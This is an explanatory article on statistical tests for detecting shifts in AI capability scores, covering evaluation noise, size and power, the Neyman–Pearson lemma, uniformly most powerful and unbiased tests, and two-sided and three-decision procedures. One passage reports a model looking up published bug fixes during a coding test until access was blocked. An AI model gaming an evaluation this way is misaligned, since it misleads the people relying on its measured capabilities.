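# Statistical tests for detecting shifts in AI capability scores over time

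## What does it mean to test whether a capability score has shifted?

A capability score is the share of test questions or tasks that an AI model gets right, or an index built from many such shares. Developers, customers and safety evaluators measure these scores repeatedly and compare each new one with a baseline, which is an earlier score or trend. Scores vary from one measurement to the next even when the model stays the same. A statistical test for a shift is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding when a change is too large to attribute to chance.

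Suppose a model gets 70% of 1,000 questions right in March and 73% of 1,000 questions right in April. The model may have improved, or it may not have changed at all.

A language model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. It usually picks its words partly at random, and even with that randomness switched off, its answers can change because tiny rounding errors build up differently from run to run. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, ran one model twice with exactly the same command, and 1.3% of its answers changed between right and wrong. Those changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall score barely moved. Scores vary more on long tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 attempts by AI agents at a set of software-repair tasks, where the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending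 on the run, so a three-point rise on a test like that could easily be run-to-run variation.

The questions are a matter of luck too, if April's differ from March's. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness whatever, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Another 100 questions from the same source could easily reverse the order, since the number right has a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of about 5. The two kinds of luck add up:

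total variance = variance from the choice of questions + variance from the model's answers

Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces only the variance that comes from randomness in the model's answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking every question twice then cuts the total variance by a third, and asking more times can cut it by at most two thirds.

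Miller treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. The score estimates θ, the share of the whole pool that the model would get right. A jump means that θ itself has risen, and a drop means that it has fallen. If a model scores 70% on 1,000 independent questions, the standard error (the typical distance between the score and θ) is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 1000}$, or about 1.4 points.

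People often skip this calculation. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing models, reanalyses one public ranking of many models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models are statistically indistinguishable from noise.

### Null hypothesis, size and power

A test starts from a null hypothesis, the statement the tester tries to reject, which here is "θ is still 70%". The alternative hypothesis is the change the tester is looking for, such as "θ is now above 70%". *Hypothesis testing, type I and type II errors* (Banerjee, Chitnis and colleagues, 2009) compares the tester to a judge, who presumes innocence and convicts only on strong evidence. A false alarm (a type I error) is like convicting an innocent defendant, and missing a real shift (a type II error) is like letting a guilty one go.

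Suppose March's 70% is exactly right and April's questions are a fresh draw from the pool. If nothing has changed, the number of correct answers in April will average 700, with a standard deviation of about 14.5. A tester might announce a jump only if the model gets at least 725 right. An unchanged model would reach that score by luck about 4.5% of the time.

That 4.5% is the size of the test, written α, which is the largest probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when it is true. If the null hypothesis covers a range, such as "θ is 70% or lower", the probability of rejection depends on θ and is highest at exactly 70%. A model whose θ had fallen to 65%, for example, would almost never reach 725. Most testers keep the size at or below 5%, though there is no deep reason for that number, as Kübler and colleagues acknowledge while using it.

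A tester can also check the size experimentally by comparing a model with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a check, run on two samples from the same model. If a method keeps finding shifts in such comparisons, its actual size is larger than stated.

Power is the probability that the test rejects when a given real shift has happened. It has no single value, because it depends on the shift:

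| True θ in April | Probability of at least 725 correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 70% (no change) | 4.5% (false alarm) |
| 71% | 16% |
| 73% | 65% |
| 75% | 97% |

So this test would miss a true three-point gain about one time in three. Requiring more than 725 correct answers would make false alarms rarer but missed gains more common. Asking more questions reduces both. With 4,000 questions and a size of 5%, the power against a true θ of 73% exceeds 99%. Banerjee and colleagues give 80% as a common target for power, and call that figure somewhat arbitrary too. Two tests of the same size can also differ in power, so statisticians study when one test is more powerful than all others of that size.

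In the example the model got 730 right, so the tester reports a jump. The p-value is a finer measure of the evidence. It is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, and for 730 it is about 2%. This is not the probability that the model is unchanged, which also depends on how often models change in the first place. Nor does a large p-value show that the model stayed the same. With only 100 questions, 73 right would have a p-value of around 30%, and a real three-point jump would usually produce a similarly inconclusive result.

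### One direction or both

The rule above is a one-sided test. It checks only for an increase, so a tester following it would have announced nothing if the model's score had fallen to 50%. A two-sided test checks for shifts in either direction. NIST's *Product and Process Comparisons*, a chapter of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, has a factory example of each. Lines on a photomask (a stencil for making chips) must be 500 micrometres wide, and too wide is as bad as too narrow, so the test is two-sided. The test for light bulbs is one-sided because they must last at least 500 hours on average, and lasting longer is not a problem.

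A two-sided test is less likely to detect a rise than a one-sided test, because the tester has to split the allowance for false alarms between the two directions to keep the size at or below 5%. In the example, with at most 2.5% on each side, the tester declares a shift at 729 or more correct answers, or at 670 or fewer. The power against a true rise to 73% is about 54%, compared with 65% for the one-sided test.

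A tester may be tempted to look at the score first and then run the one-sided test for whichever direction it moved. Each one-sided test has a false alarm rate of about 4.5%, but choosing between them this way raises the rate to about 9%. The tester therefore has to choose the direction before seeing the data. *The Search for Significance*, a study of p-values in experimental psychology, notes that readers can't verify this, so researchers may switch to a one-sided test when the two-sided one disappoints. Recording the choice beforehand in a dated document is an easy remedy.

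### Four comparisons

"Nothing has changed" can mean several things, depending on what the new score is up against.

One test compares a new score with a **known baseline**. The null hypothesis is that θ equals a fixed number, or lies on the safe side of it. This suits a threshold written into a policy, or an old score based on so many questions that its error hardly matters. It doesn't suit an ordinary old score, whose error must be counted too. If March's 70% came from a separate draw of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference grows to about 2 points and the one-sided p-value rises from 2% to about 7%, so the three-point increase is no longer significant at the 5% level.

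**Two versions on the same questions.** *Beyond the Mean* (2026) calls the comparison of model versions the most routine evaluation in language-model development. The null hypothesis is that both versions have the same θ. Only the flips, the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, help show which version is better. Kübler and colleagues show that if θ is equal, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other, like a fair coin. Suppose the 73% version gained 65 questions and lost 35. A fair coin gives 65 or more heads in 100 tosses about 0.2% of the time, so this result is strong evidence of a difference, whereas the same scores would be weak evidence if the versions had answered different questions.

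**When one deployed model is measured repeatedly**, the null hypothesis is that θ has stayed at its baseline value at every measurement so far. The alternative is that it moved at some unknown date, and the tester cares about the detection delay, the number of observations or days between the real shift and the alarm. Repeating an ordinary test also raises the risk of a false alarm. A fresh test of size 5% every month against a known baseline has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for this situation with a looser null hypothesis, that the model's behaviour has moved by no more than a tolerance ε set by the auditor. If ε is zero, any change counts as a shift.

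When **a new model is compared with its developer's past trend**, a rise is expected, so the null hypothesis is that the new model's score follows the earlier models' trend, within the usual scatter. If each of a developer's recent models scored about three points higher than the one before, then 73% after 70% is what the null hypothesis predicts. The test is for a trend break, a point after which scores rise faster or slower than the earlier trend predicts.

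### The score is not the capability

Rejecting the null hypothesis shows, at best, that θ has changed. But θ describes the model together with its prompt, its tools, the computer it runs on and the grader that marks its answers, so a change to any of these other components can shift θ even if the model is the same.

The clearest case I know of in the published record would be hard to invent.

In late 2025 the team behind CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce published scientific results, reported a score of 42% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes how the same model then scored 78% when an outside researcher ran it with a different scaffold, the software that gives a model its task and carries out its commands. The team also found that its grader was marking some correct answers wrong. After it regraded eight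 tasks and dropped an impossible one, the score was 95%. Any statistical test would have detected a shift in these scores, even though the model had not changed.

A new scaffold doesn't always help, though. Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower with the scaffold that greatly raised its successor's score. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared specialised scaffolds with the evaluator's own default ones on two models and found no advantage for the specialised ones. So a tester can't correct for the scaffold by subtracting a fixed number of points.

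Even the hardware can change a score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point difference between the tightest and the most generous computing resources, with the model, scaffold and tasks held fixed. Up to about three times the recommended level, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes. Beyond that, they let the model try heavier methods, which in effect made the test easier. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and matched.

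Access to the answers can also inflate a score. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 often looked up the published fix for a software bug instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked access to the internet and the code's history, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Recording this as a drop in capability would be a mistake, because the fall came from correcting the measurement.

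A larger sample makes the estimate of θ more precise, so a test is more likely to flag a change in the set-up as a shift. To prevent this, evaluators can hold the set-up fixed or rerun the old model under the new set-up.

### Who tests, and for what

Developers mostly test for drops. Quantization, for example, makes a large model cheaper to run by storing its numbers with fewer digits, and Kübler and colleagues built their one-sided test to check whether such cost-saving changes make a model worse. For one compressed version of a model, the test detected a loss of 0.79 points across about 25,000 questions, with a p-value of roughly 0.00002. Another compressed version of the same model flipped almost as many answers, but the test found no sign of a loss because nearly equal numbers flipped from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

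Customers watch for changes that nobody has told them about. In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic later wrote that the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and that its own evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems. The complaints were justified. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, summarised the cause as faults in the software around the models, not in the models themselves. That distinction may matter little to paying customers, who bought the whole product.

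Safety evaluators look for jumps, especially in dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* states that capability measurements inform decisions under the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks. It also estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding test, are broken. For these evaluators, if a better scaffold lifts a model from 42% to 78%, the model already had the ability and the first measurement missed it. Since a missed jump may be far worse for them than a false alarm, they have little reason to accept the customary 5% significance level without weighing the two errors against each other.

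## When is one test better than every other?

Suppose a developer knows that its model answers 70% of a large pool of questions correctly. After an update, an auditor draws 400 fresh questions from the pool to test whether the model has improved, accepting at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. The simplest rule is to compare the total score with a cutoff. A second auditor might split the questions into four batches of 100 and report an improvement only if the model beats a lower cutoff in every batch, reasoning that a real improvement should show up in all of them. Both auditors can set their cutoffs to give a 5% chance of a false alarm. But if the model now answers 76% of the pool correctly, the first auditor will detect the improvement about 85% of the time and the second only about 68%.

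Under a few conditions, no other rule can beat the first auditor's 85%. Statisticians proved this first for a choice between two fixed values of the true score, then extended the result to every higher value at once.

### Two fixed values

The model gets a question right with probability p, which equals θ when questions are drawn at random from the pool. In an example test of ten questions, p is either 0.5 (the null hypothesis) or 0.8 (the alternative).

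The null hypothesis that p is 0.5 isn't enough by itself to determine which results should lead a tester to reject it. If p is 0.5, every exact sequence of ten right and wrong answers has the same probability, 1 in 1,024, so ten right answers in a row are no more improbable than any other sequence. *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933) discusses the same difficulty with stars that appear close together in the sky. Any particular arrangement of stars is improbable if chance alone placed them, so that improbability doesn't show that something else did.

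Neyman and Pearson's solution was to consider the alternative hypothesis as well as the null. They looked for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would seldom be wrong in the long run, rather than trying to learn whether each separate hypothesis is true. Such a rule specifies a set of results, called the rejection region, for which the tester rejects the null hypothesis. Among all regions with the same false-alarm probability, the best is the one most likely to contain the result when the alternative is true.

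Lehmann and Romano (2022), in *Uniformly Most Powerful Tests*, a chapter of a standard textbook, compare choosing a test's rejection region to shopping on a limited budget, where a sensible buyer picks the goods with the most value per dollar until the money runs out. The tester ranks the possible results by their probability under the alternative hypothesis divided by their probability under the null, then adds them to the region in that order until their total probability under the null reaches the allowed size of the test. Their total probability under the alternative is the test's power.

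| Number correct out of 10 | Price (probability if p = 0.5) | Value (probability if p = 0.8) | Value ÷ price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10% | 10.7% | 110 |
| 9 | 0.98% | 26.8% | 27 |
| 8 | 4.4% | 30.2% | 6.9 |
| 7 | 11.7% | 20.1% | 1.7 |
| 6 | 20.5% | 8.8% | 0.43 |

If p is 0.8, the model is nearly twice as likely to get seven right as to get ten right. But counting seven as a sign of a shift produces 120 times as many false alarms as counting ten, so the tester should include ten first. With a false-alarm rate of at most 1.1%, the tester can include both ten and nine, which gives a power of 38%.

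The last column is the likelihood ratio, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma states that this way of buying is always the best. Let P₀(x) and P₁(x) be the probabilities of a result x under the null hypothesis and the alternative. The most powerful test of size α rejects when

$$\frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)} > k,$$

where the tester chooses k to make the size exactly α.

The proof is short. Let R be the region that the ratio picks out, and let S be any rival region that costs no more. Results that lie in both regions contribute equally to both, so set them aside. What is left of R costs at least as much as what is left of S. Every result left in R gives more than k units of power per unit of price, and every result left in S gives at most k, since otherwise it would have been in R. So what is left of R has at least as much power:

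P₁(R without S) ≥ k × P₀(R without S) ≥ k × P₀(S without R) ≥ P₁(S without R)

*The Shadow Price of Power* (2009) uses the economic idea of marginal cost to explain why the tester should use the ratio of the two probabilities and not, for example, their difference. The tester should keep enlarging the region until the next result would add only k times as much power as false-alarm probability, so the ratio determines where to stop.

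The best test can be usefully better than a natural-looking alternative. Neyman and Pearson compared two tests of whether a quantity had become more variable, each using five measurements and a size of 1%. The best test measured the spread around the true average, which was known, while the alternative measured it around the sample average. When the standard deviation had doubled, the best test missed the change 42% of the time and the alternative missed it 49% of the time. When it had tripled, the figures were 11% and 17%.

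The lemma is still in everyday use. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), for example, relies on it to analyse how to detect changes in language models that users can access only through an API.

### Every higher value at once

An auditor rarely knows how much a model's score might have risen. The lemma gives the best test against 0.8, but for many kinds of data a different test is best against 0.6. For questions marked right or wrong, the same test is best against both.

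To see why, suppose the model gets x of n independent questions right. The likelihood ratio of a higher value p₁ to the baseline p₀ is

$$\frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)} = \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n} \left(\frac{p_1(1-p_0)}{p_0(1-p_1)}\right)^{x}$$

The ratio depends on the data only through x, the number correct. Because p₁ is higher than p₀, the second bracket is greater than 1, so each additional right answer multiplies the ratio by the same factor. With a baseline of 0.70, that factor is 1.36 if p₁ is 0.76 and 3.86 if p₁ is 0.90. Both values of p₁ therefore rank the possible scores in the same order, with a perfect score first, then one mistake, then two.

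So outcomes enter the rejection region in the same order for every p₁ being considered. The region also reaches the allowed size at the same cutoff, because size is calculated under p₀ alone. The cutoff that is best against 0.76 is therefore also best against 0.71 and 0.90. Statisticians call a test uniformly most powerful (UMP) if it has at least as much power as any other test of the same size against every alternative.

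This works because the likelihood ratio is monotone, which means that larger values of one summary of the data, here the number correct, always favour larger values of the parameter. Karlin and Rubin (1956) studied the class of problems with this property in *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*, and the theorem now named after them covers the auditor's case. If the likelihood ratio is monotone, the UMP test of "p is at most p₀" against "p is above p₀" rejects when the summary exceeds a cutoff, which the tester sets so that the probability of rejection is α when p is exactly p₀.

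The null hypothesis here is a range of values, but it is enough to compute the cutoff from just one of them, for two reasons.

The first concerns false alarms. We can simulate each answer by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and marking the answer right if the number is below p. Raising p can turn wrong answers into right ones but never the reverse, so it cannot lower the chance of reaching the cutoff. If that chance is 5% at p₀, it is at most 5% for every smaller p.

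Second, any other test that keeps its false alarm rate to at most 5% over the whole range must also do so at p₀. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no test meeting that limit at p₀ has more power than this one against any higher p₁.

Lehmann and Romano add that when p is below p₀, the UMP test also rejects less often than any other test with the same false-alarm probability at p₀. An auditor who uses it is therefore most likely to detect an improvement and least likely to report one when the model has become worse.

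Neyman and Pearson had already noticed also that when one region is best against every alternative, a tester gains nothing from knowing in advance how probable each alternative is. So the auditor doesn't have to guess whether the update more likely added two points or twenty.

People who assign a loss to each kind of error instead of fixing a size also end up with a cutoff. Lehmann and Romano show that if announcing a jump is the better decision above p₀ and the worse one below it, then for any rule, some cutoff rule does at least as well at every value of p. So people who disagree about whether 5% is the right size disagree only about where to put the cutoff.

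A larger observation is not always stronger evidence for a larger true value, and a single cutoff is not always best. *Lecture 13* (Mackey, Zhang and Wang, 2015) gives the Cauchy distribution as an example. It looks like a bell curve, but its tails are so heavy that extreme values are common. Suppose the centre of the distribution is either 0 or 1. An observation of 1.6 favours 1 by a ratio of about 2.6, while an observation of 10 favours it by only about 1.2, because a value that far out would be unusual in either case. Lehmann and Romano also cite a proof that, under weak conditions, one-sided UMP tests exist at every sample size only for exponential families, a class of distributions that includes those for counts of right answers.

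### The size that ten questions can't reach

The number correct is always a whole number, so there may be no cutoff that gives exactly the target size. *Most Powerful Tests*, a set of university lecture notes, works through the case of ten trials with p₀ = 0.5 and a target size of 0.05. Rejecting at 9 or more correct has a size of 0.0107, and rejecting at 8 or more has a size of 0.0547.

To reach exactly 0.05, the theorem allows the tester to use chance. The tester always rejects at 9 or 10 and, if the model gets exactly 8 right, rejects with probability

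$$\gamma = \frac{0.05 - 0.0107}{0.0547 - 0.0107} \approx 0.893$$

This randomised test is the UMP test of size 0.05. Its power lies between those of the two ordinary tests:

| True p | Reject at 9 or more | Randomise at 8 | Reject at 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no change) | 1.1% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.6 | 4.6% | 15% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 65% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 74% | 91% | 93% |

Auditors don't use a random draw to decide borderline cases. If they did, two auditors with the same data and the same test could reach opposite verdicts on a model that got 8 questions right, and a developer whose product was held back by the draw would have good reason to complain. According to Lehmann and Romano, the common solution is to pick a size that the test can reach exactly. The theorem then applies in full to that size, so rejecting at 9 or more is UMP among all tests of size 0.0107.

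But this solution can greatly reduce power. An auditor who treats 5% as a strict limit has to reject at 9 or more, and against a true p of 0.8 the power falls from 65% to 38%. Unless a regulation makes the limit strict, rejecting at 8 or more seems much better, since it raises the false alarm rate by only half a percentage point. The auditor has to choose this cutoff before seeing the score.

The auditor can also get very close to 5% without tossing a coin. A model can get exactly eight questions right in 45 different ways, depending on which two it misses. The auditor could list 40 of these in advance and, when the model gets eight right, reject only if its result is on the list. This brings the size to 51/1,024, or 4.98%. But under the theorem's assumptions, the evidence is the same whichever two questions the model missed, so the verdict would still depend on luck, though less obviously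 than with a coin toss.

Geyer and Meeden (2005), in *Fuzzy and Randomized Confidence Intervals and P-Values*, propose reporting the uncertainty instead of resolving it. Their fuzzy p-value is a range of values. For 8 right out of 10, it is spread evenly from 0.0107 to 0.0547, with about 89% of the range below 0.05. This describes a borderline result accurately but doesn't help someone who must decide whether to release the model. *AICO* (2025), which tests whether an input matters to a machine-learning model's predictions, keeps the random decision at the cutoff in its definition of the test.

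The gaps between reachable sizes shrink as the number of questions grows. *CamSpokenNLI* (2026) tests models on Cameroon Pidgin English and Camfranglais, and uses a one-sided binomial test to check whether they beat the one-third score expected from guessing. With 114 questions, 47 right answers give a p-value of 0.047 and 46 give 0.070, so the test has a size of 4.7% and randomising would gain almost nothing. A single answer can still change the result. One set-up scored 46, 50 and 47 in three runs, so it failed once and passed twice.

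### Four hundred questions

The auditor in the opening example has 400 questions and a known baseline of 0.70. With this many questions the score follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) closely enough to make the calculation easy. If nothing has changed, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.30 / 400} \approx 0.0229$$

A normally distributed score lands more than 1.645 standard errors above its average 5% of the time, so the cutoff is

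$$0.70 + 1.645 \times 0.0229 \approx 0.738$$

Now suppose the model's true score has risen to 0.76. The standard error becomes 0.0214, and the cutoff lies 1.04 standard errors below the true score. The measured score exceeds the cutoff about 85% of the time, which is the power of the test.

Since 0.738 × 400 is about 295.2, the model needs at least 296 right answers. The exact binomial size of that rule is about 4.4%, and its power against 0.76 is about 84%. Rejecting at 295 would raise the size to about 5.6%. The approximation is good enough for planning here, and an auditor can do the exact calculation when a score is near the cutoff.

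| True p | Probability that the test announces a jump |
|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.002% |
| 0.67 | 0.2% |
| 0.70 (no change) | 5% |
| 0.72 | 22% |
| 0.74 | 54% |
| 0.76 | 85% |
| 0.80 | 99.9% |

The second auditor's four-batch rule has less power because some results that pass are weaker evidence for an accuracy of 0.76 than some that fail. At a size of about 5%, the rule requires at least 71 right answers in every batch of 100. A model that scores 71 in all four batches passes with a total of 284, while a model that scores 80, 80, 80 and 69 fails with a total of 309. Yet the likelihood ratio in favour of 0.76 is about 2,000 times as large for the second model.

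Even the best test on the 400 right-or-wrong marks would miss a real gain of two points almost four times out of five. The auditor would need about 3,200 questions to detect such a gain 80% of the time.

Lehmann and Romano advise testers to consider the attainable power when they choose a size, and to lower the size if they can do so without losing much power. An auditor who is worried only about jumps of ten points or more could raise the cutoff to 0.771, which cuts the size from 5% to 0.1%, and still detect a rise to 0.80 about 93% of the time.

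This test, like any one-sided test for a jump, is useless for detecting a drop. If the model has fallen to 0.64, the test has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of rejecting. The mirror-image test, which rejects when the score is below about 0.662, is UMP for drops and equally useless for detecting jumps.

### What the theorem requires

Real evaluation data often break the conditions of the theorem, but each condition has a definite job in the proof.

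The auditor must fix the direction of the shift in advance, because no single rejection region is best for values of p both above and below the baseline. Below the baseline, the ranking of results reverses, and the lowest scores add the most power relative to the false-alarm probability they add.

The baseline p₀ must be a known number, so that p is the only unknown. The auditor uses p₀ to calculate how much each score would add to the false-alarm rate, and if p₀ were an estimate, those amounts would be uncertain too. The theorem also compares only tests that use the same data. An auditor who has the old version's answers to the same 400 questions can count how many flipped between right and wrong, and may do better than the UMP test based on the total score alone.

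The answers must be independent, with the same probability of success, p, on each question. The likelihood ratio multiplies the probabilities of the separate answers, which is valid only if one answer carries no information about another once p is known. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a one-sided binomial test to check whether an intervention on a language model shifts its output in the expected direction on more than half of the questions. It acknowledges that the p-values ignore any dependence between questions built from the same scenario.

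Questions can have a common probability of success even if some are harder than others. If the auditor draws each question at random from the pool and asks it once, then before the draw each question has the same chance θ of a right answer, however much difficulty varies within the pool.

The number of questions must also be fixed beforehand, because the test's 5% size holds only for a single look at 400 answers. Other stopping rules have their own UMP tests. Lehmann and Romano describe one in which the tester continues until a set number of successes. For example, the auditor could question a model until it got 280 answers right, and announce a jump if that took unusually few questions. But an auditor who watches the running score and stops when it looks high enough is using a different test, with a larger size.

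## Why is there no best test for a shift in either direction?

An update can make a model better or worse, and an auditor may have no reason to expect one more than the other. The ideal test would have the most power against both a rise and a fall, but a short proof shows that no such test exists.

In the 400-question example, with a baseline of 0.70 and a size of 5%, the best test against a rise to 0.76 rejects only when the score is above 0.738 and has 85% power. The best test against a fall to 0.64 rejects only when the score is below 0.662 and has 82% power. A UMP test of "nothing has changed" against "something has changed" would have to match the power of both tests.

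The high-score test, which rejects only for scores above 0.738, has 85% power against a rise to 0.76. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-positive rate has as much power against 0.76, unless it differs only in how it treats a borderline score. A test that also rejects for low scores must stop rejecting for some scores above 0.738 to keep that rate, which lowers its power below 85%. But the high-score test almost never detects a fall, so no single test is best in both directions.

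### Excluding the lopsided tests

Statisticians usually respond by considering only unbiased tests, which are at least as likely to reject when there is a shift as when there is none. The high-score test is badly biased because it would catch far fewer drops than an auditor who ignored the answers and announced a shift at random 5% of the time.

The restriction is fair because it would not have excluded a UMP two-sided test if one had existed. Any UMP test must have at least as much power as the random rule against every alternative, so every UMP test is unbiased, as Hult points out in lecture notes.

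Among unbiased tests there often is a winner, the UMP unbiased test. Hult gives the theorem for one-parameter exponential families, in which the probability of a result x is proportional to $e^{\eta x}$ times a factor that doesn't depend on the parameter η. The number of right answers out of n belongs to such a family, with η equal to the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The winning test rejects when the score falls below a lower cutoff or above an upper one, and two conditions fix the cutoffs:

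- If nothing has changed, the probability of rejection is exactly α.
- The power is at its minimum there, so the power curve has zero slope at the baseline p₀.

If the slope were anything else, the power would dip below α just to one side of p₀, and the test would be biased.

The proof again uses the likelihood ratio of p₁ to p₀, which is an exponential curve in x. The most powerful test against p₁ that meets the two conditions rejects wherever this curve lies above a certain straight line. The curve bends upwards, so if it crosses the line twice, it lies above the line outside the two crossings, which are the test's cutoffs. The two conditions determine the cutoffs and involve only p₀, so the same pair is best against 0.64, 0.71 and 0.90.

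Outside exponential families, a uniformly most powerful (UMP) unbiased test is not guaranteed to exist. Paindaveine's *On UMPS Hypothesis Testing* notes that nobody knows whether one exists when measurement errors follow a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavy tails. The paper proves that, for these errors, the ordinary two-sided test is UMP among tests with equal power against equal shifts up and down. For the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, the two-sided test is not UMP even among those tests at a size of 5%.

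### Why the two tails are not quite equal

For right-or-wrong questions, the slope of the power curve at the baseline is

$$\frac{1}{p_0(1-p_0)} \sum_{x\ \text{rejected}} (x - np_0)\,P_0(x),$$

where P₀(x) is the probability of x right answers if nothing has changed. The second condition makes this sum zero. Picture a see-saw that pivots at np₀, the expected number of right answers. Each rejected score sits at its own distance from the pivot and weighs as much as its probability under the null hypothesis. The test is unbiased if the see-saw balances.

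The UMP unbiased test for a normal mean puts half of α in each tail because the normal distribution is symmetric. A binomial distribution is symmetric only when p₀ is one half. With a baseline of 0.70, a score has more room to fall than to rise, so the rejected low scores lie slightly further from the expected score than the rejected high scores do, and the lower tail needs slightly less probability to balance the upper one. With 400 questions and a size of 5%, the test puts about 2.54% in the upper tail and 2.46% in the lower one.

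The imbalance grows near the end of the scale. With 100 questions and a baseline of 0.95, the upper tail gets 2.9% and the lower tail 2.1%. *On two-sided p-values for non-symmetric distributions* (2008) gives an example with a strongly skewed chi-square distribution, where the split is 3.7% and 1.3%. In *Exact two-sided p-values in natural exponential families*, Bar-Lev and Hoessly (2026) prove that for continuous data, an equal-tailed test is unbiased at every size only if the null distribution is symmetric about its mean.

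Geyer and Meeden note that the tester would also have to randomise at both cutoffs to satisfy both conditions exactly with whole-number scores. Auditors reasonably ignore all this and use equal tails. In the 400-question example, the power of an equal-tailed test is lowest at a true score of about 0.7002 instead of 0.70, which doesn't matter in practice. *The case for balanced hypothesis tests and equal-tailed confidence intervals* (2021) defends equal tails for a different reason. People read a two-sided result as a claim about direction, so each direction should have the same false-alarm rate. Still, the two choices give different p-values for a strongly skewed score, so an auditor should name the method in advance.

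### What looking both ways costs

With 2.5% in each tail, the cutoffs lie 1.96 standard errors from the baseline:

$$0.70 \pm 1.96 \times 0.0229 \approx 0.655 \text{ and } 0.745$$

The power against a rise to 0.76 drops from 85% to about 76%, and the power against a fall to 0.64 drops from 82% to about 73%. Some loss is unavoidable. McConnell (2019), in *Note on the One and Two-Sided Z Tests*, proves that for normal data the one-sided test has more power than the two-sided test of the same size against every shift in the direction it tests for.

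More questions can buy the power back. The number of questions needed is roughly proportional to the square of the cutoff (in standard errors) plus a term for the desired power, which is 0.84 for 80%. At a size of 5%, the ratio of the two-sided requirement to the one-sided one is

$$\left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{1.645 + 0.84}\right)^2 \approx 1.27,$$

or about 27% more questions. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain needs about 4,070 questions instead of 3,200. McDaid, Kutalik and Rousson (2017), in *A five-decision testing procedure to infer on unidimensional parameter*, work through a comparison of two medical treatments in which the requirement is 63 patients per group instead of 50.

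A two-sided test needs more data than a one-sided test, and how much more depends on the power and false-alarm rate the auditor wants. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it needs 42% more data for 50% power and 20% more for 95% power. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate and 80% power, it needs only about 10% more, because halving an already tiny false-alarm rate moves the cutoff very little. An auditor who is more worried about one direction can also split the 5% unequally between the two directions, according to how serious each error would be.

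### Up, down or undecided

Strictly speaking, rejecting the null hypothesis in a two-sided test shows only that θ is not exactly 0.70. As McDaid and colleagues recount, the psychologist Henry Kaiser complained in 1960 that finding an effect without identifying its direction was "a sterile way to do business". He proposed running two one-sided tests, each at half of α. The cutoffs are the same as in the two-sided test, but there are now three possible conclusions: the score has risen, it has fallen, or the auditor can't tell.

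| True θ | Verdict "up" | Verdict "down" | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | under 0.001% | 73% | 27% |
| 0.70 (no change) | 2.5% | 2.5% | 95% |
| 0.71 | 6.2% | 0.8% | 93% |
| 0.73 | 25% | 0.04% | 75% |
| 0.76 | 76% | under 0.001% | 24% |

Under this reading, a test can also detect a real shift but name the wrong direction, which statisticians call a type III error or a sign error. This almost never happens after a six-point gain. After a one-point gain, the test seldom detects a shift, but when it does, it reports a decline about one time in nine.

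Wrong-direction errors are therefore a problem of low-power tests. *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016) calculates that at 6% power, about a fifth of all rejections name the wrong direction. *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (2019) measured the rate for search systems compared on a shared set of 50 topics. When the true difference was small, a standard t-test found a significant difference 9.5% of the time, and about 7% of those findings named the wrong direction.

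*Three-Decision Methods* (Rice and Krakauer, 2022) assigns a penalty of 1 for naming the wrong direction and α/2 for giving no verdict, so at α = 5% a wrong direction is 40 times as bad as no verdict. Under these penalties, a test with less than about 12% power is worse than never giving a verdict. The 400-question test falls below that level for any true shift smaller than about 1.8 points. The 40-to-1 ratio is only a convention, but the calculation is a good reason not to use a small test to look for a small shift.

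The statisticians Lyle Jones and John Tukey argued in 2000 that the two one-sided tests don't need to share the 5%. If θ never exactly equals the baseline, it is either above or below it, so only one of the two possible announcements can be false. Each test can therefore have a size of 5%, which restores the cutoffs of 0.662 and 0.738 and the full one-sided power. In most fields exact equality is hard to believe. For example, two different medicines will differ at least a little.

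A shift of exactly zero is quite believable for AI models, because θ stays the same if a provider changes neither the model nor anything around it. A customer using the Jones–Tukey rule would then raise a false alarm 10% of the time, so the rule is better suited to a test that follows a known update.

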